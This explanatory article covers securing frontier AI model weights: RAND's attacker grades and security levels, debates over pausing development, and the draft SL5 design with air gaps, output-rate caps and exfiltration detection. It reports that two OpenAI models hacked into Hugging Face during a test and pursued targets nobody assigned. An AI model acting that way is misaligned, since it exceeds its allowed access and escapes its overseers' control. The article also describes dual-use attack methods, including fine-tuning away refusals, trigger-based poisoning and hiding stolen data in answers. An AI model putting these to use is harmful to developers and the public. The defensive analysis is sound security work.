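# Using a pause in AI development to secure model weights and AI laboratories

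## Model weights, the attackers who want them and the five security levels

A pause to secure model weights is a proposal in AI governance. Developers of the most capable AI systems would stop, or markedly slow, the work that makes those systems more capable, and would use the time to protect the systems and their laboratories, mainly against foreign states. Proponents worry that a company may build a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands before anyone knows how to keep an intelligence service from copying it.

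A frontier model is among the most capable models that exist when its developer builds it. It is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of text, compare its guess at each next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly, many times over. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model.

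### What a thief gains from a copy

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or about 750 words of text. The thief's saving has probably grown since then. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), puts the growth of training compute for frontier models at roughly fivefold a year.

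Besides chips, the thief needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. This is a small obstacle because many employees have to know the architecture, an engineer can memorize it, and RAND thinks an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can filter and log requests and answers and ban customers, but a thief runs the model on machines the company cannot see. The model will still tend to refuse harmful requests because it was trained to, but the thief can remove that tendency with a little more training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a paper on models that companies run in-house, counts this among the consequences of weight theft.

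Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. The thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so there is nothing to return, and the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers or check that every copy is gone. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but changing a model leaves the stolen version as useful as before. Security that arrives after a theft therefore protects only later models, so it is important for good security to be in place before a dangerous model exists.

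### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Some are mundane, such as exploiting outdated software, getting a password from an employee, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. Others are forms of espionage, such as bribing or blackmailing staff, getting an agent hired, or tampering with equipment before the supplier delivers it. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the great majority of these techniques, though not necessarily against an AI company.

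The techniques an attacker can use depend on its resources, so the study sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each grade's budget is for one operation against one target.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access to the target |
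| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far less of everything except access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several trades, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

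The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each technique is for each grade of attacker. A defensive measure belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers can manage the technique it guards against. They rated eight techniques infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company can be well defended against criminals and still have no defence against those eight. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

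The five security levels mirror the five grades, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, such as a hobbyist who tries one known attack on thousands of targets.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic professionals, such as a skilled lone hacker who gives the target a few weeks.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, for example a disgruntled employee with legitimate access.
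- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, such as one of the hundred or more that a top state's intelligence service can mount in a year.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states, the handful that such a state cares about most.

RAND writes that a system at the lower levels can "likely" stop the attacker, but for SL5 it says only that a system could plausibly stop most operations. It added that SL5 was not achievable in 2024. The experts disagreed widely about the two upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed much more closely about SL1 and SL2. The levels that matter most for theft by states are therefore the ones experts agreed on least, and "SL5" is better read as the best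 defence that experts could specify than as a guarantee.

The word "most" needs careful reading at SL4 too, because RAND's feasibility scores concern a single operation, while a determined state can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's defences have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt and that attempts are independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent.

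### Insights and tampering

Weights are one of three things a laboratory has to protect. Another is its algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, which exist in code, in documents and in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the two by what a thief can do with them. A thief can use stolen weights the same day, whereas a stolen training method can't be run but helps with every model the thief later builds, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers. The method may therefore be worth more than the weights to a state with a large AI industry.

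Insights are also much harder to guard. A weight file of several terabytes is slow to move and easy to monitor. But participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Insights also add up quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The study therefore sets five separate security levels for insights, and accepts that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights.

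The remaining concern is integrity, meaning whether a model and the systems around it are still as the developer made them. An attacker who can alter a laboratory's systems may not need to take anything out of them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes insiders who maliciously modify an internal model, possibly together with outsiders. There is a partial precedent in ordinary software. RAND cites a 2010 press report that the hackers who broke into Google were able to alter its source code. An adversary might also tamper in order to steal, by poisoning training data so that the finished model reveals a company's secrets in response to a trigger.

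RAND's 2024 security levels rate protection against theft and copying, but not integrity. A laboratory that reached SL5 for its weights would therefore have no rating for its resistance to sabotage. Some measures help with both, such as SL3's frequent comparison of systems with a known good configuration, but a pause that aimed only at SL5 could end without establishing how well laboratories resist sabotage.

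### Breaches and thefts on record

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. It noted other breaches, including one of Microsoft's email systems, and warned that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

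Weights have also leaked without a known break-in. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The distinction between leaks and known break-ins presumably explains how the two findings can both be true, though the result for the developer is the same.

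Evidence of attempts has grown since then. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Chinese hacking groups are targeting proprietary AI research and models. Google's researchers reported in September 2026 that the targets also include organisations that use AI in government, the military, health care and the media. The security firm Proofpoint traced a phishing campaign, running since at least April 2025, in which a China-aligned group tried to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. These findings do not show that any weights were stolen.

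Developers have certainly copied the abilities of other companies' models on a large scale through distillation, in which they put many questions to a strong model and train a weaker one on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had sent its Claude model millions of queries through around 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and judged that the Chinese government likely knew. RAND lists distillation among its 38 attack vectors. However, distillation imitates only some of a model's abilities and doesn't take the weight file, so securing that file more tightly would not stop it.

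RAND's examples of attackers are all people, but in the summer of 2026 AI models became attackers too. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) reported. The break-in happened during a test, but the breach was real. No state was behind it, and it did not involve the theft of OpenAI's weights.

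The lack of a known state theft should give very little comfort. Most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, and it comes from people whose job is to worry about such attacks, but it fits the incentives. A state that has copied a model gains nothing by announcing it, and a company that discovers the theft has reasons to keep quiet.

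The lack of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has already stolen frontier weights, and expects one such theft in ten to become public. By a rough calculation, learning that none has become public should lower that estimate only to about 28 per cent. The lack of public cases is also not evidence that a theft did take place. Because the public record is such weak evidence either way, arguments about a pause have to rest on what states can do and what they want.

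### Forms of pause

The word "pause" covers several measures, which differ most in whether developers create new and more dangerous weights while they last.

In a training delay, one developer postpones one training run and carries on with its other work. Nobody can steal the model from that run because it does not exist yet, but the delay protects nothing else. Other companies go on training, and the same developer may keep training its existing models to make them more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training run. A laboratory that delays only the large initial run can therefore still produce more capable weights.

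In a hold on release, the developer finishes the model but keeps it from the public. Anthropic has done this with Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations may use for defensive security work, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A hold has some security value. Distillation becomes harder because fewer outsiders can query the model, and a model that need not serve millions of customers over the internet is easier to isolate. But the weights already exist, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, points out that a thief can take a trained model before anyone has put it to use. It concludes that a check against theft has to come before training, and a hold on release comes after it.

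Under an agreed slowdown, several developers reduce their pace together but don't have to stop, so new weights still arrive, but later. If the agreement halved the speed of progress, a dangerous model that was two years away would be four years away, and security teams would have two more years to prepare. That would be very useful if they used the time.

Only a general halt, in which every frontier developer in every country stops making models more capable, prevents more dangerous weights from appearing. Even then, much depends on which work the rule bans. If it bans large training runs but permits research, researchers keep accumulating insights in the least protected parts of the laboratory, and the first models after the halt could be much more capable than the last ones before it. A halt also does not by itself make existing weights more secure, because somebody still has to improve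 the defences around them.

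## Three views on using a pause to improve security

People who agree that AI laboratories are too easy to steal from disagree about whether slowing AI development would help protect them. Some think that developers will adopt strong security only if they all slow down together. Others want to build the defences now while development continues. Sceptics expect developers to waste much of the extra time, or doubt that outsiders could tell how they had used it.

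### Slowing down so that security can catch up

The case for a pause rests on three premises. The first is that strong security has to be in place before a dangerous model exists. The second is that strong security slows development, so a company that adopts it alone falls behind its rivals. The third is that the company would not fall behind if its rivals slowed down too. If all three hold, a shared slowdown would let developers adopt security measures that would now put them too far behind their competitors.

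One reason for the first premise is that nobody can undo a theft. Another is that a thief could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. If a model makes a laboratory's researchers ten times as productive, a state that copies it gets the same help for its own laboratories, and the original developer's lead may vanish at once. Even a developer that had been careful in every other way would then have a strong reason to cut its safety testing short, because a rival with the same model might not test at all.

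The time available also seems to be shrinking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a dangerous model was two years away at the old pace, it would be one year away at the new one, but a secure data centre would still take just as long to build.

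Strong security slows development mainly by making researchers' work harder. A researcher who can now load a model onto an ordinary company machine and start an experiment would have to work inside an isolated system, wait for approvals and do without much outside software. Security also takes money and good engineers away from other work.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and strict security slows it by a fifth. It loses a fifth of a month's progress every month, so its lead is gone after 15 months. If the rival adopts the same measures and slows by the same fraction, the company keeps its lead.

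Developers have written this worry into their safety policies. In versions published by 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each kept the option of lowering its safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones, subject to conditions such as publicly acknowledging that it had done so. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

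Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a company can't easily prove to outsiders how well it protects its weights, and publishing the details would help attackers. Its competitors may therefore assume that it is skimping on security and do the same. This argument implies that a shared slowdown must include some way for companies to check on one another. As a modest first step, each company could state what level of security it would choose if it had no competitors, and openly acknowledge when it falls short.

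Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of slowing down together, which he argues for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In September he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also gone after targets nobody had given them, and he thought more capable agents could do the same with catastrophic results.

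When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. Models were then too weak to show the deception and other misbehaviour that researchers wanted to study. Today's models do show it. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. He wrote that coordination would give developers that time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

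That last claim is the third premise, although he made it about alignment, and it doesn't automatically extend to security. Researchers need capable models to study how capable models misbehave, but a company can vet its staff or inspect its suppliers without a capable model. It could have started much of that work in 2023. Amodei's reason for thinking a pause would once have been too early therefore doesn't apply to security, where an early start would only have helped.

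Under his plan, companies would first give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In September, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders watch the company without slowing it down, and that an agreement among competitors would require an exemption from American antitrust law.

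By the end of November Anthropic had gone further on its own, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that a developer can put security first without waiting for its rivals. Amodei's remark also helps to explain why he wants them to join in.

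Amodei's November essay set out two ways for a government to slow AI development. It could limit the computing power used for AI research, or it could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until their safety and security had improved to match. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei is open to both but prefers blocking, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. New legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted.

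Blocking of this kind is a resumption condition, a rule that lets paused work restart only after the developer has met a stated standard and someone has checked that it has. A company that finishes its security work sooner can therefore resume training sooner, whereas a limit on computing power gives it the same amount of time whether or not it does anything useful with it.

Amodei's essays support training delays and an agreed slowdown, but not a general halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He considers it undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Anyone who wants to halt all frontier development therefore needs arguments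 beyond those in his essays.

RogerDearnaley, a reader of the November essay, used rough numbers to explain why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he imagined a company that gives AI an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly itself, and 60 per cent if a competitor does. That company could reasonably ask everyone to slow down, but stopping alone would be a bad bet, and every company in the race may think it is the careful one.

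A shared slowdown would be hardest to agree with China. Amodei holds that American companies shouldn't slow down unilaterally if Chinese laboratories are free to keep advancing. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore backs restrictions on chip exports, measures against unauthorised distillation and stronger protection against model theft. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits later.

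Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By the earlier calculation, a lead of that size would last between two and a half and five years if American companies gave up a fifth of their speed and Chinese companies kept theirs, or 6 to 12 months if American companies stopped entirely. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of Anthropic's strategy, agrees with Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But these estimates hold only if nobody steals the leading model, because a successful theft could end the lead in a day.

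The argument is partly circular, because developers need a slowdown to secure their weights but need secure weights to slow down without losing their lead. They could presumably solve this by slowing down in stages, with a short or mild slowdown that relies on their existing lead, then a longer one once better security protects it.

International agreements face the same circular problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check each other's compliance with limits on AI. Both authors then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Many possible agreements would restrict how countries use a powerful model, so inspectors would have to know about every running copy. One promising method is to keep the weights inside a particular data centre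 and monitor it closely, but this would not detect the use of a copy that had already been stolen and was running elsewhere.

Inspection also creates security problems. To confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model, inspectors might re-run part of its declared work, which would require a facility that both countries trust not to leak the details. Scher and Thiergart therefore list protecting weights among the measures that governments must start early if they want the option of an agreement later. They also note that the United States could do without an agreement if it kept its lead through export controls and very strong security. It could then regulate frontier AI at home without fearing, at least in the short term, that others would build it elsewhere.

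### Building the defences while development continues

If security has to come early, waiting for rival companies and governments to agree on a slowdown may make little sense. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, proposed in 2025 that the United States start building the defences immediately. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published his plan for a national effort towards SL5. Nevo argues that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years from being able to protect them.

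Nevo's central idea is optionality, meaning that the government and industry would develop everything they need to reach SL5 quickly, without necessarily using all of it at once. He accepts trade-offs between speed and security, but argues that an option "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". Researchers can keep working as they do now while engineers design tamper-resistant hardware and test a secure data centre elsewhere.

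One view separates developing security measures from working under them, which the argument for a pause treats as a single burden. Developing the measures takes money and specialists, but researchers slow down only once a company puts the measures into effect. A shared slowdown might make it easier for companies to adopt the measures, but they don't need one to prepare them.

Nevo agrees with advocates of a pause that competition discourages companies from investing in security. He adds that even a company with no competitors would bear only a fraction of the harm that a security failure could do. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in an AI system and saves it for wartime, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it. Economists call such harm to others an externality, and externalities are a standard argument for public spending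 or regulation.

The proposal assigns much of the work to the government because it has resources and powers that companies can't buy. Some of its technology for protecting equipment against tampering has so far been too sensitive to share. It can grant security clearances, which would let it warn company staff about classified threats, and it can change the employment laws that limit how thoroughly a company may investigate applicants. Nevo would also have the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't replicate. A company that has never faced a top-grade attacker would learn whether its defences work.

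The most expensive part is a secure data centre. IFP's plan starts with a feasibility study, followed by small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not train new ones. The last stage is full-scale construction of a government-owned data centre, costing tens of billions of dollars. In an emergency, a company could also move a model to a pilot site if it proved after training to be too dangerous to leave where it was.

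An emergency shelter is an alternative to a pause, because development continues until a dangerous model appears and only that model moves into the shelter. However, the weights would stay in an ordinary data centre throughout training and until somebody recognised the danger, so an attacker who was already inside could copy them before the move. The shelter would still protect the model from attackers who arrived later.

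A separate project, the SL5 Task Force, is already working on the technical side. It is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, and has about 50 participants from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data centre operators and the national security world. They are drafting a standard for SL5 and building prototypes. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to make American laboratories able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. One of its leaders, Lisa Thiergart, also co-wrote the paper on verifying international agreements, so support for early security work doesn't rule out an interest in limits on AI.

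One practical reason to think this work can go on alongside AI development is that much of it falls to people who don't train models, such as construction firms, hardware engineers and counterintelligence officers. Stopping a training run frees AI researchers and chips, but neither is much use for inspecting a supply chain. More capable AI might even speed up some security work, for example by finding software flaws or rewriting old code. Nevo's proposal describes this benefit cautiously, because attackers can use new tools immediately while defenders usually have to test them and get approval first.

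The weakness of optionality is that companies might not use the option. The proposal leaves open whether the government would require companies to adopt SL5, pay them to do it or leave the choice to them. If the choice is left to them, companies will face the same competitive penalty as before for moving their researchers into a more restrictive system. Public money can make the equipment cheaper, but it can't easily make up for the slower research.

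The SL5 Task Force itself thinks that, on the present course, laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Even a laboratory with everything ready would need some months to activate SL5. If a dangerous model arrived during those months, the laboratory would have to hold back development or accept the risk of theft. Successful preparation might therefore still end in a pause, though a much shorter one than if the laboratory had started from nothing.

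### Doubts that developers would use the time well

Sceptics of a pause can agree that theft is a serious danger and still expect a pause to do little about it. Their simplest objection is that it would be too short. Some security work takes a long time however much money or staff it gets. If a new facility takes years to build, a company can't complete it during a training delay of a few weeks. The company would resume training with somewhat better passwords and access rules, but without the protection needed to stop a capable state from stealing its model weights.

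A resumption condition would in principle answer this objection, because the pause would last until the work was finished. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. But Anthropic judges its own progress, and it loses money and competitive position every week it waits.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell a real pause from a pretended one. In the LessWrong discussion that StanislavKrym started, the commenter Archimedes asked whether anyone could know that the announced delay wasn't "safety-washing". He suggested that Anthropic might have just finished the initial training of one generation of models and might have planned to spend the following weeks on later stages anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Neither offered evidence about what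 Anthropic had planned. The suspicion is hard to dismiss because a company that trains its models in stages always has periods when it isn't doing initial training.

Embedded evaluators could help here, since they would see the company's plans and its use of chips. Under Amodei's proposal, they could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could remove sensitive information. That exception matters more for security than for most subjects, because a detailed account of a laboratory's weaknesses would help an attacker. The public might therefore see only the evaluators' overall judgement.

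Checking a pause across several countries would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, given strong political will, but that most of the methods they studied need years of research first. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away, if governments let them in. A country could cheat by spreading one large training run over many smaller data centres, so inspectors might have to watch sites with only a few thousand chips. These checks would establish only that training had stopped. Somebody would still have to try to break into the laboratories to test whether they had become harder to rob.

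A long pause could also leave companies with less money for security and less reason to spend it. Companies fund security from sales and from investors who expect more capable models. If a pause lasted for years, both sources might shrink, and struggling companies may be tempted to cut security. Managers also find it easier to justify expensive precautions for a model due in six months than for one the government has postponed indefinitely.

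The little evidence on investors, however, suggests that they didn't treat Anthropic's delay as a disaster. The company had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before it announced the delay, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, as WPXI reported. But share prices move for many reasons, and a six-week delay at one wealthy company can't show how investors would react to a general two-year halt.

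Some experts think that nobody can control the speed of AI development. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, said in *Anthropic CEO calls for slower AI model development amid rising risks* (Das, 2026) that competition and business pressure would keep models improving, and that China might go ahead if the United States stopped. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie said that people who think they can control the speed of development are "just deluding themselves". Neither was talking about security spending. But if they are right, a shared slowdown isn't possible, and a company that pauses for security bears the full competitive disadvantage.

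Governments' first reactions support that doubt. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Their agreement might be enough for a slowdown among the leading American companies if the antitrust problem can be solved, but it does not limit anyone in China.

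Even companies willing to improve their security might not improve it enough. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices attract staff and customers and so push its competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz objects that even the leading company's standards are still far too low, and that Anthropic is speeding up AI development in order to lead the race. He is talking about safety in general. On security, even if every developer matched the best current practice, a capable state might still be able to steal from all of them.

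### Three questions of fact

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that people could in principle find out, such as how long the security work takes. If a company can close its worst weaknesses in a few weeks by moving engineers from research to security, even a short training delay is worth having. If most of the protection depends on buildings, new hardware and trustworthy suppliers, a short delay achieves little, and the case for starting the work early becomes much stronger. Preparing SL5 may also take a different amount of time from switching it on, in which case the best time for a pause is late, when the preparations are complete.

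Whether developers would use a pause to improve security depends on what is stopping them now. If it is competition, a shared slowdown removes that obstacle, and companies that already want better security can work on it. If companies are holding back because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, a slowdown doesn't change that, and only regulation or public money will change what they do. Nevo names both causes, and both could easily be present, so the practical question is how much each contributes.

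A year-long pause improves security only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Foreign intelligence services wouldn't stop for an American pause, and they could use the time to get agents hired or to study a laboratory that had stopped changing. Rivals outside the agreement would get closer to the frontier. But a pause that covered all the leading developers would slow the development of the AI tools that attackers use, and it would keep the weights in today's poorly defended data centres from becoming more valuable to steal.

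## What protection against the most capable states requires

The SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a standard for RAND's highest security level, has produced the most detailed public design for keeping model weights from a top state. The preliminary first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers mainly measures that companies have to plan years ahead. A laboratory would also need many ordinary security measures.

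The design protects "covered models", meaning models that pass a capability threshold. Each company sets its own threshold, so a company that sets it too high could follow every rule and still leave a dangerous model outside the protected area.

### Isolating the weights

The laboratory would do its most sensitive work on a private network with no connection to the internet. That network would contain weight enclaves, isolated parts of a data centre that are the only places where staff may hold and use the weights. A researcher in a San Francisco office could send a question to a model in a distant enclave and read the answer, but could never open the weight file.

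An air gap, meaning the absence of any internet connection, keeps out hackers trying to break in from abroad, even if they know of a software flaw that nobody else has found. But it also means researchers can't search the web, download a software library or use a cloud service from the machines they work on. Staff have to screen outside material in a separate staging area before transferring it to those machines. An air gap doesn't stop a bribed employee, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list digital access to air-gapped networks among the techniques available to attackers.

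Only programs on an approved list may run in the enclaves, and staff must test and digitally sign each program before it enters. This guards against malicious or faulty code that could copy the weights from inside, but it also prevents researchers from writing and running code interactively there. Someone who studies how a model works internally usually runs a small test, looks at the result and changes the test. If approving each change took a day, 20 rounds that now fit into an afternoon would take four working weeks.

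Researchers can run unreviewed code in the rest of the private network, on confined machines with few privileges. AI models could run experiments there too. This arrangement protects weights better than it protects research ideas, because much of the research happens in this less restricted part of the network.

Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff must encrypt any large data transfer between enclaves and carry it on physical media such as disks. A spy who taps the cables between two data centres therefore can't collect the weights, and a stolen disk is unreadable without the key.

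This rule could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which a company might want to do if no single site has enough chips or electricity. Chips that train a model together have to combine their updates repeatedly, often every few seconds, and a full set of updates can be as large as the model. A courier can carry that much data but can't make the trip every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could train separately and exchange updates by disk once a day. They don't know whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand attacks by the most capable states. If the links could, couriers would be unnecessary.

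### Limiting how fast data can leave

An enclave still has to send out answers, so its boundary can't be completely closed. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap is supposed to work even if an attacker has defeated every other defence and nobody has noticed.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. A cap on outgoing data limits theft in this way only if it covers every way out. An employee could bypass it by carrying out a disk, so the design also needs guards and locked rooms.

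The smaller the model, the lower the cap must be. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. Dividing 2 TB by the capped outbound rate gives the shortest time in which a thief could copy the model.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | About 27 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | About 23 days |
| 10 kB/s | About 6.3 years |

At 10 Gbit/s, a thief could copy the weights in about 25 minutes, before a security team had time to respond. At 1 MB/s, the team would have about three weeks to notice the theft. At 10 kB/s, a full copy would take about six years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

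These times assume that the thief wants an exact copy. A thief who accepted a slightly worse model could compress the file, and a copy a quarter of the size would take about 19 months instead of 6.3 years. Defenders therefore need a margin. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to set the limit according to the size of the model and the expected attacker, but they leave the exact thresholds as an open question.

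### Serving users through a narrow channel

A low limit on outgoing data is hard to keep because the service must also send data to its customers. Suppose each customer receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, or 200 bytes a second. A limit of 10 kB/s would then serve only 50 customers at once. A service with a million simultaneous customers would need 200 MB/s, and a thief who could use all of that bandwidth could copy the 2 TB model in less than three hours.

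Before the draft standard appeared, Thiergart (2025) asked in a conference talk, *Security*, whether a laboratory could keep running models for users under SL5. Under the draft, only people inside the laboratory can use a covered model, because the private network has no publicly accessible systems. Thiergart and colleagues justify this restriction by predicting that the most capable models will be worth more for automating AI research than for serving customers. A company could still sell weaker models, but it could not sell its best one while that model stayed under SL5. For a company that depends on those sales, losing them may be a much greater sacrifice than slower research.

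Even use inside the laboratory could make the limit hard to keep. If 100,000 copies of a model worked on AI research, each writing 50 tokens a second, they would produce 20 MB/s of text, or 2 TB in 28 hours. But most of that text could stay in the enclave. The laboratory could remove the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its conclusions, or have the strong model write short experiment plans for weaker models outside to carry out. If only 1 per cent of the text left, copying the weights would take at least 116 days.

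Compression can help thieves, but it also helps legitimate users because ordinary language compresses very well and weights generally don't. A company could therefore compress its answers and lower the limit without cutting off its users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which would write the full text for the customer. The limit on the strong model's output could then be extremely low, though customers might get worse answers if the gateway model asked poor questions.

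A company could also place a limit further inside the data centre. Many services combine text with images or sound, and the servers that assemble these answers need fast connections to the outside. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) proposes keeping the language model on physically separate servers that can send only the model's output to the servers that assemble the answers. The company could then send out large images without giving the machines that hold the weights an equally fast connection to the outside.

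Even with limits on volume, an attacker could hide stolen data in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks whether the model would have produced each answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but if the company fixes the source of randomness, the server can work out roughly what each answer should be and flag departures. By the paper's estimate, a two-day theft would take over a year with this check in place. The basic scheme only detects suspicious answers, but a company could also hold each answer back until it passed the check.

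Such a check has to run on a huge number of answers without constant false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a statistical test that a company can apply after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In trials on four models, it quickly caught all the simulated attackers who didn't know the source of randomness. Within 250 responses, it missed some attackers who knew the source and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

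That rate is too slow for stealing weights in most settings, but it is fast enough for stealing ideas. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing 2 TB of weights would take about 530 trillion tokens. A page of 2,000 characters would take only about 530,000, which a busy service produces in moments.

### Chips that use weights without exposing them

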